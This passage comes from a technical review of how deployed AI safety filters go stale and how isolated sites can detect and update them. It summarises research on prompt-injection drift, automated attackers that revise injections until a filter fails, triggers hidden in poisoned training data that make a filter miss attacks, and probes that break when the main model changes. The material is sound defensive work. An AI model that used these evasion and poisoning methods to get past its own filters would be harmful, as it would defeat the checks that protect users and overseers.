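Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks keep diversifying and that a test set fixed at one date would miss later combinations. They are right, as the total number of combinations grew by 28% during 2026, but new ones became rarer relative to the number of injections. By the summer of 2026, the researchers had to collect about 200 injections to find a new combination, four times as many as in late 2025. Some slowing is inevitable when the number of labels is fixed, and the slowing fits the gradual change in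 jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues found.

The number of combinations that first appeared in 2026, 133, doesn't measure the share of attacks that would be new to a filter from 2025. A new combination may be a familiar instruction in a new place, which a filter that reads only the text might easily catch. An injection with completely new wording can also belong to an old combination.

The mix of attacks also shifted. Role manipulation, in which text on the page tells the assistant to take on a different role, rose from 21.4% of distinct injections in late 2025 to 34.8% in the summer of 2026. A shift like this can make a filter less accurate even if no new kind of attack appears. If a filter missed 20% of role manipulations and 10% of everything else, its overall miss rate would rise from 12.1% to 13.5%. That increase is small, but it would be larger for a filter that was much worse at catching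 the growing type of attack.

The way a site prepares its documents affects that weakness. When the researchers converted pages from HTML to Markdown, a simpler text format, and kept the full injection, the tested models caught about 14 to 16 percentage points fewer role manipulations. The drop was only 4 points for injections that openly tell the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions. A site that changes its document converter could therefore find that its filter immediately catches fewer attacks, even if the filter and the attacks stay the same.

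The dataset probably understates how much attacks changed because it leaves out injections that both got past the assistant's filter and matched none of the 25 patterns. The most unusual attacks are the most likely to do both. Every injection is dated, but the researchers don't report training a detector on earlier injections and testing it on later ones. They suggest such a test, which would be the closest thing yet to a new version of the ten-month jailbreak study.

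Two wider surveys of the web suggest that most injections are still simple and repetitive. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or about one page in 100,000. A few recurring templates accounted for most of the injections. An old filter that recognises those templates would still catch most injections on the web.

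Google searched monthly archives of the public web for known injection patterns and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Most looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and few used the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. The search covered almost no social media and would have missed injections with unfamiliar wording. Google expects these attacks to become more common and more sophisticated soon, though the 32% rise supports the prediction about their number more than the one about their sophistication.

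Attackers who focus on one target could weaken a filter's protection much faster than a year of ordinary drift would. Chen and colleagues put a filter trained on their own dataset in front of a Gemini model. It blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections, and only 1.4% of the attacks achieved their goal. When an automated attacker could revise each injection up to 64 times after seeing how the assistant responded, 84% succeeded, compared with 94% without the filter. This attack requires feedback after each attempt, so an outsider would struggle to run it against a hospital's internal assistant without a copy of the same filter to practise on.

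### Other production records

Uber's situation is closer to that of a hospital or bank, because it runs an open-weight filter on its own servers. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company uses a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to check messages to and from its customer-facing assistants. Hosted models were too slow to meet its limit of a tenth of a second per check.

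The filter reads a list of what each assistant may and may not do. Staff respond to new attacks or features by editing that list, so most updates require no retraining. The team had also tried a classifier trained on examples for each assistant, but it became less accurate when the rules changed. In a test with four simulated assistants, one round of edits to the list of permitted requests cut the share of unwanted messages the filter let through from 9.9% to 4.7%, with almost no change in false alarms.

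Uber reports that in production the filter wrongly blocks less than 1% of messages and wrongly allows less than 2%. These are single figures with no dates, so they can't show whether the filter was getting worse between edits. The rate of wrongly allowed messages also looks low, given that the same model let through 15% of a general set of attacks in the test Uber used to choose it, though real traffic may contain easier attacks than that test did.

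Google gives even fewer numbers for its filters. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a cycle much like Sangfor's, in which staff catalogue each new attack, generate variants and retrain the filters on them. For urgent threats, Google first changes a rule, for example to block a text pattern, because this is faster than retraining a model. Gavish doesn't say how many attacks are in the catalogue or how often Google retrains the filters.

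None of these companies reports what happened when its own policy changed. The nearest evidence comes from the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu. In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled 50,000 posts under an old and a new version of the rules on hostility between men and women, and 10,000 posts (20%) changed label. They built this collection to test adaptation to new rules, so it may well contain a larger share of borderline posts than the platform as a whole. The labels also cover four risk levels, so some posts may have moved only from low to medium risk.

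Even a much smaller share would be a large loss in one day, since ordinary drift added only about five percentage points to the miss rate over the ten-month jailbreak test. Unlike drift, though, a policy change has a date that the deployer knows in advance, so a hospital or bank can order the matching filter update before the new rules take effect.

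## Experiments on noticing that a filter has gone stale

Staff can plan for a policy change, but they have to notice drift themselves, and a filter that misses an attack records the prompt as harmless.

Suppose the miss rate in the earlier example of 100,000 prompts with 100 attacks rises from 2% to 5%. The filter now misses five attacks instead of two, and the number of blocked prompts falls from 1,097 to 1,094. Chance moves that number by about 30 in either direction, so nobody would notice the drop. Reading the logs hardly helps, because only about one in 20,000 of the prompts that got through is an attack. An isolated site also has no vendor watching it and none of the customer complaints that helped Sangfor find its gaps.

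### Watching the filter's scores

A site without labels can still watch the scores its filter gives. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a common way of doing this:

1. While the filter is working well, the software records its scores on 100 or 200 prompts. This reference window never changes.
2. As new prompts arrive, the software keeps the latest 100 or 200 scores in a sliding window and drops the oldest.
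3. After each prompt, it calculates the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance between the two windows, D = max |F_now(x) − F_ref(x)|. Here F(x) is the share of scores at or below x, and the maximum is over all values of x. If 95% of the reference scores but only 70% of the recent ones are at or below 0.1, D is at least 0.25.
4. If D passes a threshold, the software sends an alert. To set the threshold, Leong ran 50 streams of harmless prompts, noted the largest distance in each, and took the 97th percentile of those 50 values.

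Leong tested this on four filters: Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and two small classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a new kind, such as reworded harmful requests, public jailbreaks or prompts in Singlish. A run counted as a success if the alert came after the change and a matching stream with no change triggered no alert.

The monitor succeeded in 86.8% of 800 runs. With a window of 100, it detected a change after about 40 prompts of the new kind on average. It never missed a change entirely, and all its failures were alerts that came too early or on the unchanged stream. The delay depended on the filter as well as the change. For Singlish, the monitor needed 32 prompts with DeBERTa and 94 with Llama Guard, so a site can't assume that the delay measured on one filter will hold for another.

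False alerts are a bigger practical problem. About 5.6% of the unchanged 500-prompt streams triggered a false alert. At that rate, a site would get about 11 false alerts per 100,000 prompts, though this estimate is rough because all the unchanged streams used the same 500 prompts.

Leong then tested DeBERTa's monitor on a more realistic mix of 3,768 harmless prompts, including code, creative writing and longer conversations. The rate of false alerts rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on a representative sample of the mix lowered it to 2.6%. A hospital should therefore collect its reference scores from every department that uses the assistant, and collect new ones when another department joins.

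### A change in scores is not a loss of accuracy

These results don't show that the monitor can detect a stale filter. The prompts before the change were harmless and most of those after it were harmful, so the scores of a perfectly accurate filter would have jumped too. The monitor also sent alerts for one kind of change that consisted mostly of harmless text. Leong had hidden harmful requests in long documents, but the software cut each document to 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful part from 200 of the 300.

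It is also likely to overlook the attacks that matter most. Biswas found that detectors give missed attacks very low scores, similar to those of harmless prompts. When Leong used 22 prompts that had been altered until DeBERTa scored them as safe, DeBERTa's monitor failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs.

Attacks at a real site are also too rare to change the overall pattern of scores. In the main test, every prompt after the change was of the new kind. In a simulation with smaller shares, the KS monitor reached an 80% detection rate only when at least 20% of prompts were of the new kind. Two methods that add up small deviations over time could detect a share of 4%, after about 930 prompts. In the example of 100,000 prompts, attacks make up 0.1% of traffic, so even if every attacker switched to a new technique overnight, the share of new attacks would be one-fortieth of what the more sensitive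 methods could detect.

Score monitoring is therefore more useful for noticing changes in ordinary use, such as a new department or a new letter template. Such changes can make the filter block many harmless prompts, and staff can check a sample of blocked prompts when the monitoring raises an alert.

Leong also tested an automatic correction that starts after an alert. For each prompt, the system rules out neither, one or both of the labels "harmful" and "harmless", and abstains unless exactly one remains. It is designed to keep the true label for 90% of prompts. To maintain that rate after a change, it gives more weight to old labelled examples that resemble the new prompts.

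The correction failed for three of the four filters. The program that estimated resemblance could tell old and new prompts apart perfectly, so it gave every old example the same minimum weight, and the correction changed almost nothing. For Llama Guard, rewording the harmful requests cut the share of prompts whose true label was not ruled out from 89% to 17.5%, and the correction raised it only to 19%. The correction worked for DeBERTa, raising the share from 39.5% to 78.5%. Compressing the filter's internal data before estimating resemblance helped Llama Guard on public jailbreaks, but Leong measured this recovery for only one kind of change. An alert should therefore go to a person, who can find out what changed before anyone adjusts the filter.

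### When the main model changes

Filters that read the main model's internal signals, as Fomin's did, are called probes. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes use far less compute than a second language model because the main model has already computed the signals, but probes trained on short inputs don't work well on long ones. A probe also relies on the main model representing text as it did when the probe was trained, so updating the main model without retraining the probe can break it. Guard models such as Llama Guard don't have this problem, because their score for a given text doesn't depend on the main model.

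Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated a model update by adding random noise to the internal representations of online comments. The noise cut their classifier's AUC from 85% to 50%, no better than guessing. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its errors with a confidence above 0.8. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining such classifiers with every model update and testing them on labelled data.

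They describe the shift as tiny, a turn of about one degree, but their formula for random noise adds noise of about 0.02 to each of the 896 coordinates of a representation with length 1. The noise then has a length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, which turns the representation by about 31 degrees.

Real updates can rotate representations that far with little harm to a probe's performance. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to chat and reasoning models built from them. The representations of individual prompts rotated by about 16 to 38 degrees in the reasoning models, yet no probe's AUC fell by more than 0.015 on either type of successor. A real update probably moves similar texts in similar ways, whereas the simulated noise moved each text at random. However, the probes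 flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded alarming, so they weren't especially good filters.

Fine-tuning is riskier than quantisation, and local sites may well fine-tune a model to adapt it to their own work. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes for two models and then updated the models in twelve ways. After fine-tuning, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. After quantisation, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory, AUC fell by that much in at most 3.3% of cases. Probes that look for personal information were the most fragile, which matters to a hospital that uses one to protect patient data. Duan recommends rechecking probes after any fine-tuning.

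A filter can also fail seriously while its AUC stays stable, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept the probe and its threshold fixed across 16 public model updates. After one update, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. After another, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUC changed by less than 0.006 in both cases.

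The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. Most of the increases came from replacing a base model with its chat version, which a deployer would rarely do. The rate stayed within a factor of two in six of the nine comparisons that mostly involved newer chat models or later stages of their training.

A site needs no new labels to check whether its filter has gone stale. It keeps about 1,000 harmless prompts, runs them through the new model and counts how many the filter flags. If the count has risen from 10 to 150, staff raise the threshold until the filter flags only 10 again. In nine comparisons, resetting the threshold this way brought the average false alarm rate back to within 2% of its target.

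This simple count was also more useful than a KS test on the same prompts. When the false alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, the count gave a warning 94% of the time and the KS test 97%. But in the other cases, the count gave a warning 11% of the time and the KS test 46%.

Resetting the threshold doesn't necessarily restore detection. After the update that caused 15% false alarms, the reset filter caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, down from 39.6% before it. Staff still need labelled attacks to find out what the filter misses.

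### Importing a dated test set

The most direct way to measure staleness is to run the filter on labelled attacks that are newer than its training data. An isolated site can import such a test set the same way it imports software. Each attack should be dated by when it first appeared, so that staff can compare how well the filter detects attacks from before and after its training.

The number of attacks needed depends on how small a change the site wants to detect:

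n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the original miss rate and p₁ is the higher rate that the site wants to detect. The constants give the test a 5% chance of a false alert if the miss rate is still p₀, and an 80% chance of detecting a rise to p₁. Detecting a rise from 2% to 5% takes about 190 attacks, since (0.230 + 0.183) / 0.03 ≈ 13.8 and 13.8² ≈ 190.

| Original miss rate | Miss rate to detect | New attacks needed |
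|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | about 1,400 |
| 2% | 5% | about 190 |
| 19% | 29% | about 106 |

The last row fits the Microsoft team's filter. The formula is approximate. An exact calculation for the second row gives 226 attacks, and the site would conclude that the filter had got worse if it missed nine or more of them.

These numbers assume that the site knows the original miss rate exactly. If it has to estimate the 2% from an older test set, it needs about 460 attacks in each set. The attacks must also be genuinely different. A set that puts 19 harmful requests into each of ten jailbreaks has 190 prompts, but the filter may miss or catch all 19 versions of a jailbreak together.

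Frequent testing brings more false alerts. A site that runs this test every month with new attacks has a 46% chance of at least one false alert in a year, even if the filter hasn't changed. The site can use a second test set to confirm a bad result before updating the filter.

New attacks may also be harder than old ones, which would raise the miss rate of any filter. The supplier can run its latest filter on the same set and send the result. If the latest version catches attacks that the installed one misses, updating will probably help, but if both miss them, the site needs a different filter or another safeguard.

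### What a site can learn from its own logs

A site can use its own logs, but not imported attacks, to measure how often the filter blocks its staff by mistake. However, a hospital's prompts may contain patient details that the hospital can't keep for long. It could delete the prompt text and keep the filter's score and decision, the filter version, the date and the department. Those records are enough to monitor scores and to notice when one department's share of blocked prompts suddenly rises.

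Labelling requires access to the text, but staff who are already allowed to see the records could label a sample and then keep only the labels. A random sample is good for estimating false alarms but nearly useless for finding misses, because 500 prompts would contain only 0.5 attacks on average. Staff would find more misses by reading prompts that the input filter allowed but a second guard model or the output filter flagged. Testing what a suspicious prompt does to a model, as Piet and colleagues did, could reveal a few more.

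Machine labels can reduce the amount of human labelling. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two in this way:

estimated error rate = M + (h − m)

M is the filter's error rate on a large sample according to a labelling model. On a small sample that people have also labelled, the filter's error rate is h by their labels and m by the model's. If M is 3%, h is 4% and m is 2%, the labelling model has missed some errors in the small sample, so the estimate rises to 3% + (4% − 2%) = 5%.

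The method sends an alert when there is strong statistical evidence that the average error rate since monitoring began has exceeded the original rate by more than a chosen margin. Its limit on false alerts covers the whole monitoring period, however often the site checks. A hospital could run a larger open-weight model on site overnight to produce the labels, so no prompts would leave the building.

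So far, the savings look small. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a model that answered exam-style questions, with one human label and 15 machine labels at each step. The error rate passed the limit at step 280. The combined method sent an alert at about step 500, compared with step 530 for human labels alone, saving about 30 human labels. Both delays were long, even though the settings allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alert. In a separate test on images, a method without human labels never sent an alert.

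Zhang and colleagues didn't test safety filters, where the rarity of attacks would cause another problem. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, nearly all the errors in a random sample will be false alarms. A hospital could therefore use the method to detect that its filter was blocking more harmless questions, but it would be very slow to detect a rise in missed attacks.

A site that uses a probe also needs stored text to check it after a model update. If the site can't keep real prompts, staff could write 1,000 typical requests about invented patients. But Shire and Kim cite a study in which resetting the threshold worked only when the stored prompts came from the same population as those used to validate it. Staff should therefore compare the probe's scores on the real and invented prompts before deleting the real ones. The KS distance is well suited to this comparison.

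## Experiments on ways of updating a filter

A site with a stale filter doesn't always need a new model. Staff can change a threshold or edit a list of rules in minutes, while retraining takes thousands of labelled examples and large graphics cards. The table lists six methods, from least to most demanding, for a site whose vendor does any training. Sizes are calculated at two bytes per parameter.

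| Method | What enters the site | Computing at the site |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the threshold | Nothing | One run over stored harmless prompts |
| Rewriting the policy | A text file | A filter that can follow written rules, typically 4 to 20 billion parameters |
| Refreshing a store of attacks | A file of examples and summaries | A search, plus language-model calls for each prompt |
| Adding a specialist | A small model (about 1.2 GB) and a new router (1.2 to 16 GB) | The router for every prompt, specialists for some |
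| Fine-tuning on a few examples | A file of up to a few tens of megabytes | No more than before |
| Retraining | A whole filter, about 16 GB for eight billion parameters | No more than before |

### Moving the threshold

A new threshold helps most when a filter's scores have shifted but still rank inputs in the same order, as happened with some of Shire and Kim's probes after a model update. A few local labels can help set the new threshold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites a finding that 50 labelled examples can restore most of a classifier's lost calibration.

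Recalibration is less useful when the correct answers themselves have changed. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested systems that decide only the cases they are confident about. After a small simulated change in the correct answers, fresh labels brought precision back to 91%, but the system then decided only about half as many cases. After a change twice as large, it decided none, so a filter like this would send everything to human reviewers.

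Some products let staff adjust more than one threshold. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a filter that accepts a threshold and a list of harm categories with each request, so a hospital could use one setting for its public website and another for the toxicology ward without restarting anything. Qwen3Guard offers only a strict and a loose mode.

### Rewriting the policy

Some guard models read the organisation's rules along with each prompt, so staff can change what the filter blocks by editing text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, available in 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter versions, writes out its reasoning about the policy before giving a label. This reasoning helps staff find badly worded rules, although it sometimes cites rules that aren't in the policy.

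OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a test that uses several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if the model applied every policy correctly. The larger model did so for 46.3% of the texts and the smaller one for 43.6%, compared with 32.1% for the general model from which OpenAI made the smaller one. These scores understate the models' accuracy on individual policies. A filter that was right 85% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would score about 44%. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies it used.

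The small version is probably enough for most sites, since its F1 on a public set of chatbot prompts was 79.9, against 79.3 for the large one. But OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and it warns that gpt-oss-safeguard can be slow and need a lot of computing power. For its own similar model, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content to check. A hospital could do the same, but any attack the small classifier missed would never reach the larger filter.

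Filters seem able to handle long policies. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes an eight-billion-parameter filter that judged 88.4% of texts correctly when the policy contained 51 to 100 rules. The four-billion-parameter version did about as well overall, but the 0.6-billion-parameter version was less consistent.

Filters have more trouble applying a new prohibition than lifting an old one. *SingGuard* (2026) tested filters on content whose correct label had changed with the policy. The filter with the best average correctly allowed 72% of newly allowed content but caught only 57% of newly forbidden content. An ordinary Qwen model with eight billion parameters caught 38% of the newly forbidden content. A bank that bans a new topic by editing the policy should therefore test the new rule before relying on it. Uber's approach of listing the requests each assistant may accept could work better against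 new threats, because staff don't have to name each one.

### Refreshing a store of known attacks

*GuardrailAgent* compares each prompt with the three most similar jailbreaks in a store of known ones. If the match isn't close enough, a language model checks the prompt against short summaries of attack techniques from research papers. Staff can update the filter by adding entries.

To see how quickly the store becomes useful, the researchers started with an empty one and added only the jailbreaks that the output check caught. Detection at the input rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attacks. For attacks built from a fixed template, detection reached nearly 100% after a handful of examples. It stayed much lower for TAP and PAIR, two methods in which a language model rewrites the jailbreak for each request. A store is therefore a good defence against copied jailbreaks staff might find online,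 but a weaker one against an attacker who writes new ones.

With a full store, the system caught 93.1% of jailbreak prompts and flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless ones. At that rate, it would block about 1,600 harmless prompts in the example of 100,000, more than most hospitals would want to review.

The system also can't run offline as built, because it searches the web for new attacks and uses GPT-4.1-mini, a hosted model. Each input check took 6.8 seconds, mostly spent waiting for that model. A local model might be faster but less accurate. Switching to Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered input detection from 93.1% to 85.6%, so a site would have to repeat the test with whatever model it can run.

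Even so, a store has the advantage that isolated sites can update it without retraining the filter. *LiSA* (2026) argues for this approach when failures are rare, feedback consists of occasional user reports, and repeated training is impractical. A hospital could add the few attacks it finds and import those found elsewhere as a text file.

### Adding a specialist and a router

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) divided 15 categories of harm among five small specialist guard models. Another guard model, the router, reads each prompt and chooses which specialists should check it. If the router chooses none, the prompt passes. To cover a new area of harm, the researchers trained one new specialist, left the old ones unchanged, and retrained the router on a fifth of the data from all areas.

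One experiment simulated five areas of harm appearing one after another. Single guard models fine-tuned on each area in turn got worse at identifying the type of harm, while the specialist system kept more of its accuracy. When all the training data was available from the start, the two approaches were nearly equal, with F1 scores of 71.0 and 70.5 for identifying the type. The main benefit of specialists is therefore easier updating.

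The gain also depends on the subject. The specialist for harmful actions by AI agents scored 94.4, compared with 80.6 for a single model of the same size that covered all subjects. The specialist for non-violent misconduct did slightly worse than the single model. Larger specialists did little better than small ones, which is useful for sites with weak hardware.

The router is the weak point, because a harmful prompt that it doesn't send to any specialist gets through, however good the specialists are. This matters most for new jailbreak techniques, which can disguise any kind of harm. Adding a specialist should help with a new harmful topic, but the router itself has to recognize harmful prompts in a new disguise. The router can also be a larger download than a specialist. One with four billion parameters takes up about 8 GB, nearly seven times as much.

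### Fine-tuning on a few examples

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, gave an early demonstration that a vendor can turn one observed attack into enough training data for an update. They chose six jailbreak strategies, such as encoding the request or hiding it in a piece of computer code, and proceeded as follows:

1. They took one successful example of each strategy.
2. A language model with 70 billion parameters summarised the strategy and wrote about 1,000 variants, each asking for something different.
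3. They combined the 5,000 to 6,000 resulting attacks with an equal number of harmless prompts.
4. They fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on this data with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged.
5. They reset the threshold so that the system refused as many prompts as before.

The success rate of new attacks using the same strategies fell by 99.6%. For altered versions, such as Morse code in place of a simpler cipher, it fell by 93.6%. When the researchers trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% when they used all the generated variants.

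A vendor could send such an update as a file of a few tens of megabytes at most, since LoRA leaves the rest of the filter unchanged. A list of text patterns would be even smaller. Peng and colleagues had a language model write patterns that matched the observed attacks, which cut the success rate of the same strategies more than fifteenfold. The patterns did much worse on altered attacks, so a list of them is best used as a stopgap until the fine-tuned filter arrives.

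These results depend on the defender identifying the first successful jailbreak after it happens, which many sites can't do. Peng and colleagues also warn that a fast response may not be enough where a single harmful answer can do serious damage. The harmless prompts used in training came from the same collection as those used to measure refusals, so false alarms might be more common among a hospital's staff than in the experiment.

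*AdaptiveGuard* applies LoRA to a much smaller filter, with 137 million parameters, which a site could plausibly update itself. The filter measures how far each prompt lies from its training data and flags distant ones as possible new jailbreaks. In testing, it identified 95.5% of unfamiliar jailbreaks. However, prompts from a new hospital department may also lie far from the training data, so staff should check the flagged prompts before the filter learns from them.

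### Retraining the whole filter

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu et al., 2026) updated every parameter of an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard over 20 rounds. In each round, an automated attacker disguised prompts in ways the current filter was likely to misjudge, and the researchers then trained the filter on the results. Each round used only 500 examples, 450 of them harmless. Half were disguised and half were the plain originals.

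After training on a total of 10,000 examples, the filter caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine benchmarks, up from 84.7% for the original Qwen3Guard, and improved on all nine. A filter trained on a fixed set of disguised prompts, which the strongest version of the attacker had made in advance, caught only 89.6%. A vendor therefore benefits from generating new attacks against each new version of its filter.

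The harmless training examples were as important as the attacks. The filter trained with both kinds of harmless prompt passed 98.8% of a set of everyday practical questions, while the one trained without any passed 58.2%. The second filter also detected more harmful prompts, so a vendor that reported only detection could present it as an improvement, even though it was much worse overall.

Qi and colleagues also tested the filter on types of attack that they had kept out of training. An early version missed 54% of them, and the final version missed 26%, so broader training seems to help with unfamiliar attacks. An old version can also fail quickly against an attacker who keeps working on the problem. An attacker with 150 strategies and up to 60 attempts per request got past the filter saved at the 50-strategy stage 84% of the time, though these stages don't correspond to dates.

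The training ran on four H200 graphics cards with 141 GB of memory each, which few hospitals have. The finished filter needs no more computing power than the Qwen3Guard it replaces. Each round continued from the previous version of the filter, whereas Sangfor's process in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* starts from the base model every time.

### When a newer version is worse

Training a filter on a new threat can weaken its detection of old ones, because the same parameters handle both. Researchers call this forgetting. If the new data contains only encoded jailbreaks, for example, the training doesn't penalise changes that make the filter worse at recognising hate speech. Mo and colleagues saw forgetting in their single guard models, which they trained on one area of harm after another.

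Vendors can limit forgetting by including old examples in every update or by changing fewer parameters, and both approaches have worked in tests. Later versions of the filter in *DARWIN* resisted earlier attacks better than earlier versions. The small filter in *AdaptiveGuard* kept a median F1 of about 85 on familiar prompts, varying by only 0.4 points during its updates.

Released filters can also get worse on some subjects for other reasons, such as a new base model or a different list of harms. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 guard models on more than 100,000 examples based on real policies and regulations. It tested four generations of Llama Guard on 23 categories from Instagram's rules. Between the first generation and the fourth, average F1 rose from 29.4 to 60.5, and F1 for misinformation from 4.5 to 69.2. But F1 for hate speech, a much more common category,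 peaked at 77.7 in the third generation and fell to 73.4 in the fourth.

The differences were larger outside social media. Llama Guard 4 had a lower F1 than Llama Guard 2 in nine of the benchmark's twelve subject areas, including finance and law. F1 alone is misleading here, though. The benchmark has about as many harmless examples as harmful ones, so the published scores allow a rough estimate of false alarms:

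| Subject | F1, version 2 | F1, version 4 | Harmful caught, version 2 | Harmful caught, version 4 | Harmless blocked, version 2 (estimate) | Harmless blocked, version 4 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 64.6 | 58.5 | 83% | 61% | 74% | 47% |
| Law | 62.2 | 56.6 | 87% | 66% | 92% | 67% |
| Conduct at service companies | 52.5 | 36.3 | 39% | 24% | 8% | 7% |
| EU data protection law | 64.4 | 6.0 | 60% | 3% | 27% | 10% |

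In finance, version 2 caught more harmful prompts than version 4, mainly because it blocked most prompts. Version 4 separates harmful from harmless prompts slightly better, so a bank would be wrong to keep version 2 because of its F1 score. In law, neither version could separate them. The losses on workplace conduct and data protection look real, and the data protection loss would matter to a hospital that relied on the filter to catch requests to misuse patient records.

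Kang and colleagues wrote the harmless examples to resemble the harmful ones, so false alarms on ordinary work should be much rarer than estimated here. The comparison still shows that the newest version isn't always better, and that readers can't tell from one overall score where it has got worse.

### A test to run before accepting an update

A site can compare the new version with the installed one before switching. It needs three sets of prompts, none of them from the update's training data:

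- **Old threats:** attacks from before the installed version's release, sorted by category, plus any that the site has found itself.
- **New threats:** attacks that appeared after that release, including some from a source other than the vendor.
- **Harmless prompts:** about 2,000 from the site's own work, covering every department. Half are for setting the threshold and half for testing.

The test itself has four steps:

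1. Staff set the new version's threshold so that it blocks the same share of the first half of the harmless prompts as the installed version does.
2. They run both versions on all the other prompts.
3. For each category of attack, they count b, the attacks that only the installed version caught, and c, the attacks that only the new version caught.
4. They calculate z = (b − c) / √(b + c). A large positive value means that the new version has probably got worse.

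The first step matters because a threshold that suits one model may be wrong for another. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) reports this for small models that decide when to offer a user help. The threshold needed for a 2% false alarm rate varied more than threefold across six models, and one model lost 28 F1 points when the researchers gave it another model's threshold.

Suppose the new version misses 20 old attacks in one category that the installed version caught, and catches five that the installed version missed. The difference is very unlikely to be chance, since z = 15/5 = 3. If the counts were 12 and 7, z would be about 1.1, and the difference could easily be luck. For a single category, a threshold of 1.645 gives a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the new version is worse. A site that checks 13 categories should use a threshold of about 2.7, because at 1.645 it would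 have nearly an even chance of rejecting a version that is just as good. With fewer than about ten disagreements in a category, staff should read the prompts instead of relying on z.

The second half of the harmless prompts is used to check whether the threshold still works. By the same formula as for miss rates, about 800 prompts are enough to detect a rise in the false alarm rate from 1% to 2%. That is too few to judge each department separately, so staff should check whether any department appears unusually often among the blocked prompts.

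The site should accept the new version if it catches clearly more new threats, is no worse at catching any important category of old threats, and doesn't raise more false alarms. If the new version is better on new threats but worse on old ones, the site could run both versions and block whatever either one flags. If each filter blocks 1% of harmless prompts, the two together would block at most 2%. That may be acceptable for a few weeks while the vendor fixes the problem.

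### Poisoned training data

Attackers can influence the training of a filter that learns from attacks on it. *Rapid Poison* tests this on the method of Peng and colleagues. The attacker hides instructions in a jailbreak to influence the language model that writes the variants. When poisoned examples made up 1% of the training data, the updated filter blocked up to 100% of harmless prompts with a feature the attacker had chosen, such as a particular subject. In another version of the attack, the filter missed up to 96% of jailbreaks that contained a trigger chosen by the attacker.

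The acceptance test could detect the first kind of damage if the chosen feature is common in the site's own prompts. It would probably miss the second, because the filter behaves normally until a prompt contains the trigger. Whoever collects the examples therefore has to guard against triggers, for instance by checking the generated variants and limiting how many come from any one source.

Attack stores seem harder to poison. *Membrane* (2026) describes a store that pairs each harmful case with a similar harmless one. When an attacker who could only send prompts and feedback poisoned 20% of the new entries, the jailbreak success rate rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%, but false refusals rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. An attacker who could write to the store directly would be more dangerous.

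False refusals could be the greater risk for a hospital, since they may block information that staff need. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) examines how one successful attack could similarly lead a self-updating defence to write a rule so broad that it blocks legitimate work. A site that lets its filter propose new rules or entries should test each one against stored harmless prompts, then have a person approve it.

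## Getting updates to an isolated site, and how often

New filter versions reach isolated sites late, and testing and approving each one adds to the delay. How much the delay matters depends on which new attacks can get inside.

### What still reaches an air-gapped assistant

An air gap keeps out anonymous attackers on the internet, but a hospital's assistant still takes prompts from staff and reads documents they bring in. NERC's *CIP-007-6*, a security standard for the North American power grid, requires operators to manage patches even on standalone systems, because people can introduce malicious code into them deliberately or by accident.

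An employee who wants to misuse the assistant is probably the most capable attacker left. They see every refusal and can try again, and if the filter is an open-weight model, they can practise on a copy at home. Similar feedback let the automated attacker in *BrowseSafe++* defeat a filter that had stopped nearly all the original attacks. But employees usually log in under their own names, which should deter most of them.

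Perhaps more often, the filter blocks a reasonable question and the annoyed user pastes in a trick from a web forum. These tricks are popular, so the vendor has probably seen them by the time they reach a hospital. A recent filter should catch them, but one from two years ago may not.

Imported documents are the third route. A referral letter or supplier's brochure can contain a prompt injection. The air gap stops the injected instructions from sending patient data to an outside server, but they could still change a summary, for example by causing it to omit a drug allergy. The small detectors that Biswas tested missed most injections of this type.

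Such documents are probably rare. Khodayari and Acharya confirmed injections on about one web page in 100,000, and at that rate a hospital importing 100 documents a day would receive one every two or three years. But letters to a hospital aren't a random sample of the web, and an attacker targeting the hospital needs to get only one letter in.

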